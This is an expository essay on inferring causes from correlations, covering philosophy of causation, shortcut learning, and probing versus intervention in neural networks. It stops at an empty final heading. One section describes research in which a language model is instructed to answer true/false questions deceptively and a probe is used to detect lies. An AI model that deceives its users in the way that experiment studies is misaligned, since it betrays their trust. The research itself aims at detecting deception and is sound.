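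Faithfulness can also fail. Birth control pills might promote blood clots directly while preventing pregnancies, which also promote clots. If the two effects happened to balance exactly, women on the pill would have clots no more often than others, even though the pill affects clotting in two ways. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the choice of whom to treat hides a treatment's effect. Of 100 patients, 50 recover whatever happens, 25 recover only if treated, and 25 never recover. Doctors treat half of the first group, none of the second and all of the third. The recovery rate is then 50 per cent among both treated and untreated patients, but treating everyone would raise it to 75 per cent.

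### Graphs that records cannot separate

Even when all three assumptions hold, several causal structures may fit the same record. If a front screens off low readings from storms, there are three possibilities:

- The front causes both the low reading and the storm.
- The low reading causes the front, which causes the storm.
- The storm causes the front, which causes the low reading.

We cannot use the record to decide between the first two. Suppose barometers controlled the weather. The barometer reads low on 32 per cent of days. A low reading brings a front with probability 0.89, any other reading brings one with probability 0.02, and a front brings a storm with probability 0.8, as before. Up to rounding, this world produces the same counts as the table of 10,000 days. But if we jam the barometer low in this world, a storm follows with probability 0.72, not 0.31.

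Knowing that the front arrived before the reading changed would rule out the barometer-controlled world, and so would a further correlation. Suppose children sometimes knock the barometer and make it read low. If low readings caused fronts, fronts would be unusually common after a knock. Finding that knocks correlate with low readings but not with fronts would therefore show that the readings do not cause the fronts. Papineau cites a theorem that some possible further correlation would always resolve this kind of ambiguity, but that correlation may not actually exist, and in the two-unit network it never does.

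### Venetian sea levels and British bread prices

The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices* (2001), challenged the common-cause principle with two quantities that both happen to rise. San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, reproduces his invented figures for eight years:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
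| Sea level in Venice | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Bread price in Britain | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

The sea level and the price of bread are each above their own average in four of the eight years. If they were independent, both would be above average in about two years, but both are above average in all of the last four. Sober holds that they rise for separate reasons, so they have no common cause. A longer record would not remove the correlation as long as both kept rising.

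One reply is that Sober's figures are associated but not correlated. According to San Pedro, the economist Kevin Hoover distinguishes an association in a sample from a correlation in the underlying probabilities, and argues that only a correlation calls for a causal explanation. San Pedro accepts the distinction but sees no reason why a single set of probabilities could not fit Sober's figures.

Another reply is that a common cause can always be found if it only has to meet Reichenbach's formal conditions. Mathematicians have proved that for any finite set of correlations, we can add events to the description that satisfy those conditions. In Sober's case, "the year is one of the last four" already satisfies them, because both quantities are certain to be above average in those years and below average in the others. But the date does not raise the sea or the price of bread, so this defence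 saves the principle by counting things as common causes that plainly are not causes.

Quantum mechanics provides a different kind of exception. Measurements on certain pairs of particles have correlated results, and John Bell showed in 1964 that, according to quantum theory, no state of the particles' common source could screen off the correlation. Experiments in the early 1980s confirmed the theory's prediction. The principle therefore doesn't hold for all correlations, and its defenders have to say which ones it covers.

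### Why inference from correlations works at all

Pearl has called the possibility of learning causes from correlations "a gift from the gods". Papineau thinks that the nature of causation explains it. His account begins with the kind of equations that medical researchers write down. If W is weight, A anxiety and H blood pressure, and we choose convenient units, then

- W = e<sub>W</sub>
- A = e<sub>A</sub>
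- H = W + A + e<sub>H</sub>

Each *e* is a noise term, which stands for everything else that affects the quantity. Algebra allows us to turn the equations round so that weight and anxiety seem to depend on blood pressure:

- W = H − (e<sub>A</sub> + e<sub>H</sub>)
- A = H − (e<sub>W</sub> + e<sub>H</sub>)

The new equations describe the same facts about the three quantities. But if the original noise terms were independent, the new ones (in brackets) are not, because e<sub>H</sub> appears in both. Papineau proposes that the direction of causation is the direction in which the noise terms are independent. On his view, X causes Y if and only if X comes before Y in an ordered set of deterministic laws with independent noise.

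This explains why correlation is a sign of a causal link. Two quantities that depend on separate noise terms are independent, so if they are correlated, one depends on the other or both depend on something further back. It also explains why faithfulness usually holds but can fail, since two routes can cancel out. And it gives Papineau an answer to Sober. The laws behind the figures connect each year's bread price to the previous year's, and do the same for sea level. No law connects the two quantities within a year, so their correlation is not the kind that indicates a cause.

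Papineau describes his account as a return to a regularity theory whose laws have a direction. He admits that people can contrive equations with independent noise that run against the real order of causes. He would exclude such equations because they are not truly lawlike or would not fit into a larger set of laws, but he leaves most of the details to a forthcoming book. Until those details are available, the account is a promising explanation of why the methods work but a less secure definition of causation.

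The account also helps to explain why observation alone cannot identify the causes in the two-unit network. Papineau assumes that every quantity has its own source of variation. The units a and b have none, because the input fixes both completely. The same holds for the activations of a large network in ordinary use, although different components may respond to different parts of the input and so vary partly independently. An investigator who sets an activation by hand supplies the independent variation that the network lacks.

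### Is it circular to define causes by interventions?

Woodward uses interventions to define causation as well as to discover it. In Baumgartner's summary of the theory, X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would be associated with a change in Y while all causes of Y that are not on a path from X to Y stay fixed. Critics object that this definition is circular. An intervention is itself a cause of X, and each of the four conditions for being an intervention also refers to causes.

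Woodward replies that the conditions concern how the manipulation is related to X, and to Y by routes that bypass X, so none of them requires us to know whether X causes Y. An experimenter can find out that a coin toss controls the barometer and has no other influence on the weather, and then check whether storms correlate with the readings. People do learn new causes from experiments, which would be impossible if they had to know those causes first.

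This removes the damaging form of circularity, but the theory still explains one causal relation by means of others, so it cannot explain what causation is to someone with no causal knowledge. Strandin argues that the usual formulation looks like an analysis of the concept but cannot succeed as one, and suggests restating the theory to avoid that confusion. Woodward never claimed to reduce causation to something else. His definition still has content because it conflicts with rival theories. On his view, a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death, since watering it would have made a difference. A theory that requires causes to pass energy to their effects implies that the failure cannot cause the death.

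The definition also runs into difficulty if the pill's two effects on clotting cancel out, because giving women the pill then doesn't change the rate of clotting. Woodward therefore distinguishes a total cause from a direct one. In this case the pill is not a total cause of clots, but it is a direct cause, because it would change the rate of clotting if a separate intervention held pregnancies fixed.

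The other difficulty is that it may be impossible to change some causes without also affecting the outcome in another way. Any physical process that moved the moon, for example, might also disturb the tides directly. Woodward counts an intervention as possible if we can use a well-supported theory to work out what would follow from it, as we can with Newton's theory of gravity for the moon. But this means relying on accepted laws in cases where no one could do the experiment.

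Woodward's definition requires only modest prior causal knowledge in a network. An investigator needs to know that a line of code overwrites one activation and changes nothing else before the later layers run, and engineers can check this.

### Does an experiment yield only more conjunctions?

A follower of Hume may say that interventions provide no new kind of evidence. Someone who forces a barometer's reading down sees a hand move, the reading fall, and whatever weather follows. They never perceive a necessary connection between these events, so the experiment only adds more observed conjunctions.

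The added rows come from a different process, which changes what we can learn from them, even though Hume's follower is right about what the experimenter sees. When a coin toss sets the reading, a low reading is no longer evidence of a front, and the share of low readings followed by a storm drops to 31 per cent. To treat that figure as a measure of the barometer's effect, we have to assume that the coin has no connection with fronts and that jamming the instrument does not otherwise affect the weather. Humeans and non-Humeans alike need these assumptions, because the counts alone do not establish them.

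A Humean can therefore value experiments, as Hume did, without believing that they reveal hidden powers. An experiment produces combinations of events that would otherwise be rare or absent, and these show which regularities break down. For example, once people start jamming barometers at low readings, storms no longer usually follow low readings, but they still usually follow fronts.

Interventions that nobody ever makes are harder for the Humean to account for. If no one ever changes a unit of the two-unit network, its entire history contains only the two undisturbed rows, which do not distinguish a from b. The Humean's best answer is to appeal to regularities outside the network. The computer that runs it follows the same laws as every other computer, and multiplying by zero has given zero on countless other occasions. Together with the network's weights, these laws imply that setting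 b to zero would change the output and setting a to zero would not. Opponents will ask what makes the laws hold in the untried case, as they ask about every law, but both sides expect the same output if someone sets b to zero.

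## What a model can learn from observed regularities

A network in training learns to predict whatever has usually followed in the past, much as the observer Hume described comes to expect it. Whether the network can learn more than this depends on what the training procedure rewards and what the training data contains.

### What prediction error rewards

Suppose a network receives only a barometer reading and outputs a probability x that a storm will follow. The standard measure of error for such predictions, called cross-entropy, is −ln x when a storm comes and −ln(1 − x) when it doesn't. If storms follow a fraction y of low readings, the average error on days with a low reading is

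L(x) = −y ln x − (1 − y) ln(1 − x)

In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, a study of how language models draw inferences, Pietsch shows that this error is smallest when x = y. In the barometer table, storms followed 72 per cent of low readings, so training moves the network's output x towards 0.72. A network that output 0.31, the probability of a storm when someone forces the reading down, would have an average error of 0.95 instead of 0.59, so training would move it away from 0.31. The error depends only on the recorded frequencies, which would be the same if low readings caused storms.

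Associationism is the view that minds learn by forming and strengthening links between experiences. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues that the success of neural networks gives this view modest support. Associationists held that one or two basic processes explain most learning, and a single procedure, gradual error correction, now trains networks to continue text, generate images and play games. In Pavlov's experiments, a dog came to expect food when it heard a bell. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a model of such learning in 1972, in which each link changes in proportion to the gap between the outcome and the animal's total expectation. Rescorla later called a standard rule for training networks "virtually identical" to this model. Rothschild adds that the abilities of current models have undermined the old objection that associative learning is too weak to produce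 language or reasoning.

For Hume, each new pairing strengthens the habit, but in Rescorla and Wagner's error-correction model, a pairing changes nothing if the animal already fully expected the outcome. If a dog already fully expects food when it hears a bell, a light that always accompanies the bell gains no strength. How much strength a cue gains therefore depends on which other cues already predict the outcome.

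Rothschild limits the comparison to training. A trained language model can work through a problem step by step, which looks more like reasoning than conditioning, and its attention heads have no counterpart in associationist psychology.

Clatterbuck (2023), in *Hume's Externalist Gambit*, uses Hume to explain how simple associations could produce structured thought. On this reading, the idea of lightning brings up the idea of thunder because people have experienced the two together, and the mind needs no third idea of a connection between them. Language adds more regularities, since people hear the word "triangle" with triangles of many shapes and the word comes to link them all. Someone who thinks of an equilateral triangle and concludes that all triangles have equal angles will then recall other triangles that refute this. Clatterbuck uses this account to defend networks as models of the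 human mind. It also suggests that a language model could learn structure from text without anyone building that structure into the network.

Wu (2026) objects in *Hume's Representational Conditions for Causal Judgment* that such comparisons include Hume's account of how expectations change but leave out what he required for a judgement such as "fire causes burning". The ideas of fire and burning must come from sense impressions. The word "fire" must call up an organised set of instances that the person can use to test the judgement. And the sight of a fire must pass some of its liveliness to the idea of burning, so that the person feels convinced and acts accordingly. According to Wu, language models meet none of these conditions, because they learn from the statistics of text, select among words without organised concepts, and produce outputs without conviction.

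Wu's claim about organised instances is the most doubtful, since Clatterbuck uses the same part of Hume to argue that words can organise them. Wu's requirements of sense impressions and felt conviction are a stronger reason to deny that a language model has beliefs in Hume's sense. But meeting them would not help a learner distinguish causes from events that merely accompany an effect. Someone who had watched a barometer for years could meet all of Wu's conditions and still believe that a falling reading causes storms.

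### How a network comes to rely on the wrong cue

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube clearly visible on an X-ray. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a training set of 1,152 chest X-rays. Half show both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half show neither. A network can classify every image correctly by detecting either the collapsed lung or the drain.

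A small calculation shows why training might favour the drain. Suppose a network computes a score w<sub>L</sub>L + w<sub>D</sub>D, which should be 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. Let L be 1 when the lung looks collapsed and D be 3 when there is a drain, because the drain stands out more, with both 0 otherwise. The weights start at zero, and each changes in proportion to the error multiplied by its input, so w<sub>D</sub> grows three times as fast as w<sub>L</sub>. Learning stops when the score reaches 1, at w<sub>L</sub> = 0.1 and w<sub>D</sub> = 0.3, so the lung contributes 0.1 to the score and the drain contributes 0.9.

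This network makes no errors in training, but it gives a score of only 0.1 to a collapsed lung that nobody has treated yet and 0.9 to a healed lung with the drain still in place. The link between drains and collapsed lungs is not a coincidence, since doctors insert the drain because the lung has collapsed, but the link fails for patients who still need a diagnosis.

In a well-known case, a network for detecting pneumonia relied on markers that differed between hospitals, not on signs of disease in the lungs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that the markers were informative because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others. Suppose 30 per cent of one hospital's X-rays show pneumonia and 2 per cent of another's. A network that identifies the hospital can then improve its predictions without examining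 the lungs. Developers often test a network on images set aside from the same collection. These images carry the same markers, so accuracy stays high until someone uses the network elsewhere.

Medical images contain many such cues. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, demographic imbalances and hospital workflows among their sources. The problem persists in large pre-trained models adapted to medical tasks. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports on PathoROB, a test of 20 models for analysing tissue samples, which used 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the images more strongly by medical centre than by biology. This alone does not show that their diagnoses depended on the centre, but when the researchers deliberately tied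 centres to diagnoses in the data, models with more access to technical cues made more errors.

If two cues always occur together in the data, choosing between them requires information from outside the data. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* uses an AI agent to judge whether a feature marks something that is not itself evidence of a collapsed lung, such as a chest drain. This judgment requires prior knowledge that a drain is a treatment.

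### Varied cases and reports of experiments

More varied data can supply the missing information. If developers add X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs and of healed lungs with drains, the weights 0.1 and 0.3 produce large errors, and only w<sub>L</sub> = 1 with w<sub>D</sub> = 0 fits every image.

Pietsch argues that language models learn mainly in this way, by comparing varied cases instead of counting repetitions. Suppose a training sentence gives the German translation of the English word "dog", and the model must predict the last word, "Hund". The training text also contains three variants of this sentence. One calls "dog" a token instead of a word and still ends in "Hund". Another gives the French translation and ends in "chien". The third replaces "dog" with "cat" and ends in "Katze".

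A model that ignores the difference between "German" and "French", or between "dog" and "cat", will get at least one sentence wrong. A model that treats the change from "word" to "token" as important will also make errors. Reducing error therefore favours a model that identifies which words make a difference to the ending. Pietsch compares this with Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance.

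As evidence, Pietsch notes that developers look for text from many domains and delete duplicate sentences, which speeds up training and improves the models. But this does not show that frequency is unimportant, since Pietsch's own calculation implies that a well-trained model's predictions match the frequencies in its training data. Varied data help because the frequencies then differ between contexts, so a model that ignores the relevant context makes more errors.

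Pietsch accepts that the method fails when two words always occur together. The method also requires the compared cases to agree in every other relevant respect, which a collection of existing texts cannot guarantee. For example, what an author knows or wants to say affects many words at once, so one word can predict another without any causal link between the things they describe.

A language model only observes text, but some of that text reports experiments and other interventions on the world. To predict the end of a story in which a technician jams a barometer at a low reading, the model has to give a different answer from the one it would give if the reading had fallen by itself. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what a learner can infer from observing a system, but the learner can still use the results of other people's interventions.

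A model that learns this way depends on the reports being true and on connecting them with the right questions. *CausalFlip* (2026) is a set of test questions arranged in pairs that have similar wording but different causal answers. A model that has learned to associate the wording with one answer gets the other question in the pair wrong.

### What an agent must know to cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that copes well enough with changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. They measure performance by regret, the difference between the agent's expected payoff and the best achievable one. The theorem assumes that:

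1. The agent's decision affects its payoff directly, not by changing the environment.
2. The best decision depends on how probable the environment's different states are.
3. The agent's regret is low after every local intervention on the environment, and after every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on other variables, such as setting it to a constant.

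The agent is told what has changed but cannot retrain. For almost all environments that meet these conditions, anyone who knows the payoffs can use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects the payoff. The reconstruction is exact if the agent's regret is zero. With small regret, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing.

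A sailor's choice shows how the proof works. Suppose the sailor gains 1 by sailing in fine weather, loses 1 by sailing into a storm, and gets 0 by staying in harbour. Sailing is then best when the probability of a storm is below 0.5. If the sailor learns that someone has jammed the barometer low, the probability of a storm is 0.31, so sailing has an expected payoff of 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38. A sailor who thinks low readings cause storms will put the probability at 0.72 and stay in harbour, with a regret of 0.38.

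If the barometer is covered and the sailor is told that someone will create a front with probability r and otherwise prevent any storm, the probability of a storm is 0.8r, because a front brings a storm 80 per cent of the time. The best decision changes when this probability reaches 0.5, at r = 0.625. An onlooker who sees the sailor switch there can calculate 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8, the probability of a storm when someone creates a front. Richens and Everitt's procedure uses many such switching points to reconstruct the whole model.

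The theorem describes what a robust agent must have learned, but it doesn't show that any training method will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data leave the direction of causation open, no learner can use those data alone to adapt to every change. The theorem therefore supports the case against learning causes from observation alone. A model that adapts to a hundred kinds of change may still lack much of the causal structure, because the theorem requires robustness to every local intervention on every variable. Richens and Everitt expect such a model to have partial causal knowledge.

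Most agents do change their environments. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to them, for example to a robot that moves and transforms products in a factory. *General agents contain world models* (2025) is about agents that pursue many goals in one fixed environment. Those that succeed at goals that take several steps must have learned what tends to follow each action, while an agent with only immediate goals need not have. But knowing what follows each action does not always reveal how the other parts of the environment affect one another. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) gives a similar result for agents that perform well on average, though counterfactuals still cannot be determined without further assumptions.

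### Causal questions and new experiments in 2026

Models can now answer many causal questions correctly, but a high score does not always show causal reasoning. CLADDER, a program released in 2023, generates causal questions, and recent models regularly answer more than 90 per cent of them correctly. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on the questions without the description of the causal structure, and their accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

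Clarke and colleagues found accidental patterns in the CLADDER questions that explain how a model can score highly without causal reasoning. Many questions give the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment, then ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, whatever the causal structure. A simple classifier trained on surface features of the questions reached 87 per cent accuracy. Clarke and colleagues think the language models probably learned such patterns from published copies of the questions. On CounterBench, a test of counterfactual reasoning, leading models scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, close to chance. The high CLADDER scores are therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning, although a model that exploits these patterns might still reason causally elsewhere.

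Other tests require models to run experiments. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had dropped. Each model could run 15 experiments on about 25 controls before recommending a repair. It assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so models could not rely on what they had learned from text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found an effective repair and explained the fault correctly in 43 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with publicly available weights stayed below 4 per cent.

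The models did much better when the question specified what to compare. On a separate set of such questions, nine of 17 models reached at least 96 per cent accuracy. In the repair task, they often failed to test the right control, or tested it in the wrong direction after seeing a misleading correlation in the records. When a model ran an experiment that repaired the system, it recommended that repair 95 per cent of the time. A simple program that ranked controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them repaired 51 per cent of the systems, while GPT-6 Astra repaired 53 per cent.

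## Information present in a component but not used

An investigator studying how a network produces its outputs also has to choose between examining records of its activations and running experiments. The usual tool for finding patterns in activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property of the input or output from them. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable. But a property can be decodable from a component that contributes nothing to the output, just as a barometer reading can predict a storm without causing it.

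### What a probe's accuracy measures

Suppose the property is whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The investigator runs many labelled sentences through a language model and records its state at one layer. A linear probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs "plural" if the total is positive. If the state had only two numbers, h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub>, the trained probe might compute 2h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub> − 0.5. A state of (0.9, 0.4) gives 0.9, so the output is "plural", while (0.2, 0.6) gives −0.7, so the output is "singular". Training changes the probe's weights and constant but not the model. The investigator then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

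A probe can be accurate without revealing what the model has worked out. If 86 per cent of words have the same label, a probe that always gives that label is right 86 per cent of the time. A probe can also learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the second effect on an early language model called ELMo. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label. A probe can succeed at the control task only by memorising the words' labels.

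| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the small neural network is nearly as accurate on random labels. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy on parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing the real and random tasks can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but the gap in its accuracy between the two tasks was larger on the second layer, at 31.4 points.

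Low accuracy from a linear probe is also hard to interpret. If a property holds when exactly one of two numbers in the state is positive, the two numbers determine the property, but no weighted sum of them can pick it out. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats a linear probe's failure as evidence that the property is not linearly decodable, which is weaker than evidence that it is absent.

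### Unread copies and shared sources

A component can carry a perfect record of the output in a copy that no later step uses. Unit a in the two-unit network was an example. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an even simpler one, a state (y, y) in which the same property appears twice. If the later layers use only the second number, the first contributes nothing to the output. A probe can still recover the property equally well from either number, and nothing in its training favours the one that the network uses. Transformers can easily hold such copies, because whatever a component adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later component cancels it. Barez and colleagues describe some decodable information as "leftover" from earlier processing.

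A component can also track the output because the same inputs activate both it and the component that affects the output. For example, a spam filter might be trained on messages in which spam always contains both a web link and a line of capital letters. If one unit responds to links and another to capitals, a probe could predict the verdict from either unit, even if only the link unit affects it.

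Here an investigator can separate the two units by writing a message with a link and no capitals. If one unit were an exact copy of the other, no message could separate them, and the investigator would have to intervene inside the network.

### Early warnings about probes

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that networks retain information they have no use for. The researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any judgement. They then probed these networks for tense, using sentences in the past and present tenses. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8 per cent accurate, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50 per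 cent.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. With random initial vectors, the two accuracies fell to about 63 and 64 per cent, still above chance and still almost the same whether or not tense was useful. In another test, the task was to say whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance although it was irrelevant to the answer. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

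In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses what a probe can decode. To remove a property from BERT's final state, they trained a probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

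| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Parts of speech and phrase boundaries are both easy to decode, but only removing parts of speech damaged BERT's predictions. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier stage, and that the information would then simply remain in the final state. The result also depends on the task. In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly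 more than removing random directions did.

Repeating the deletion matters because a state can hold more than one copy of a property. If an investigator deletes only the first number in Jiang's state (y, y), a new probe can recover the property from the second. In Jiang's experiments, a probe retrained after the deletion of a single direction regained its original accuracy in every case. So an investigator who deletes one direction and sees no change in the output can't conclude that the network ignores the property.

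### A network that counts objects

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared what can be decoded at each layer of an object-counting vision transformer with what affects its output. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a position, much as a language model treats each piece of text. An extra position, called CLS, gathers information from the whole image, and the network computes its answer from the final state of CLS. Huang and Chang trained the network on simple images containing between one and ten black squares and rectangles, until it counted the shapes correctly in every test image.

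Huang and Chang trained probes to recover the count from positions that contained an object and from the CLS position. They also used activation patching, replacing the activation at one position with the activation from another image. In one test, the first image contained a square and a rectangle, and the second contained only the square. They inserted the activation from the square's position in the first image at the same position in the run on the second. Both images have a square there, so one might expect no change.

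| Position and layers | Can a probe recover the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Object, final layers | Yes, above 90% | No |
| CLS, middle layers | Yes, about 90% | No |
| CLS, final layers | Yes | Yes |

In the middle layers, the inserted square changed the answer from one to two, and the reverse replacement changed it from two to one. In the final layers, the object positions contained an accurate count, but it did not affect the answer. At the last layer, this follows from the network's design, because the network reads the answer only from the CLS position and no attention remains to move information there from other positions.

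The middle-layer result is more surprising, since the positions that affected the answer were poor guides to it. But a cause of a total need not contain the total, just as a single vote helps to decide an election without showing the result. The probe also had to choose the exact count from ten possibilities, whereas patching only had to move the answer from one to two. An activation that carried a rough signal, such as "there is another object elsewhere", could be enough for patching but not for the probe. In another test, Huang and Chang took the activation at a rectangle's position from an image with three objects and inserted it in the run on an image with only the rectangle. The answer rose from one to two but never to three, which fits this explanation.

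Huang and Chang suggest that attention carries information from the object positions to the CLS position in the middle layers and stops doing so by the final layers. On this account, replacing the state at the CLS position midway through the network would have little effect, because later layers would still add information from the original image. They call this account preliminary. The pattern held in all 20 pairs of images they tried, but they studied one small network and very artificial images.

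Probes can also fail to locate a cause when they succeed at every layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model that processes both images and text. It reports that a probe given the full state reached the maximum possible score at every layer, while interventions had their largest effect at one early layer. The gap between decodability and effect also varies from model to model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined directions that represent which category a concept belongs to. These directions were decodable and influenced word predictions in two Llama models, but in Qwen3 14B they were often decodable with only weak control over predictions.

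### A probe for truth

The most detailed comparison concerns a probe that other researchers designed to distinguish true statements from false ones. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave factual statements to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly using the model's state at layer 20.

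Tiwari and colleagues wanted to know which parts of that state the probe relied on, and whether the model relied on them too. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large stock. Each direction is called a feature, and this stock contained 16,384. They ranked the features in two ways:

- **By the probe:** how closely the feature's direction aligns with the probe's own direction.
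- **By the model:** how much a slight change in the feature's activation would change the difference between the logits for "True" and "False".

The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but most of the features that best match the probe are not among those the answer is most sensitive to.

The researchers then subtracted groups of features from the state and counted how often the answer changed. Removing features that were high in both rankings changed 13 per cent of answers with 16 features and 27 per cent with 54. Removing an equal number of features that were high only in the probe's ranking changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. But the probe-only features had a large effect on the probe's score, about five times that of the shared features.

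These first tests used the same statements to choose the features and to measure their effects, which can exaggerate a difference. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was much smaller. Shared features changed 12.2 per cent of answers, probe-only features changed 8.5 per cent, and random features still changed 1 per cent.

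Further tests make it harder to treat the probe as a mere onlooker. The following figures are averages over five samples of 600 statements:

| Removed from the state | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen for their actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
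| 16 features to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Removing the probe's whole direction had the largest effect, so the model depends on that direction. The problem is that ranking features by alignment ignores how active each one is. A feature's contribution to the probe's score is its alignment multiplied by its activation. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 contributes only 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5. Choosing features by contribution recovered almost the whole effect. Ranking by sensitivity alone did no better than ranking by alignment, partly because the effect of changing a feature slightly may not predict the effect of removing it completely.

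The shared features also do not control whether the model is honest. In a sample of 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the share of correct answers fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The features seem to push the model towards saying "True" whether or not the statement is true. All of these results come from one model, one layer and one kind of question.

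### Contributions that do not match effects

Instead of training a probe, an investigator can calculate what each component adds to the output. This works especially well for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train the chatbot to give better ones. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final state, so it splits exactly into direct contributions, as a logit does. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared these contributions with the effects of patching in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each model has 64 components, because each of its 32 layers has an attention block and a block of ordinary units.

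For each component, Nadaf replaced its activations on a preferred answer with those on a worse answer and measured the change in score. Nadaf then used a rank correlation to compare the components' order by contribution with their order by effect. The correlation is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The averages were −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, so a component with a large contribution was no more likely than others to have a large effect.

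In Skywork's test on helpfulness, the last three blocks of ordinary units made the largest contributions, 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but patching them barely changed the score. Patching the first such block changed it by 30.31 points. The contributions are calculated correctly, but they leave out a component's influence through later components. Nadaf also suggests that other routes make up for the loss of a late block.

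The size of the early effects also needs careful interpretation, because Nadaf replaced a component's activations at every position in the text. In the first layer, this replaces much of the information about which words the answer contains, so the test comes close to swapping one answer for the other. The correlations also rest on very little data, since Nadaf tested one pair of answers for each of three qualities (helpfulness, correctness and safety). The six correlations range from −0.445 to +0.125. They show that contributions can be a bad guide to effects, but not how bad a guide contributions usually are.

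Other scores do better in some models. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a replacement from the effect of a very slight change, which avoids running the network again for every component. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared these estimates with the real effects in two models that control robots. In one model, the correlation was 0.946. In the other, the method predicted its largest positive effect for changes to words about direction, but the real effect was negative. An investigator could not have known which model's estimates were accurate without carrying out some of the replacements.

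### When a correlation is enough

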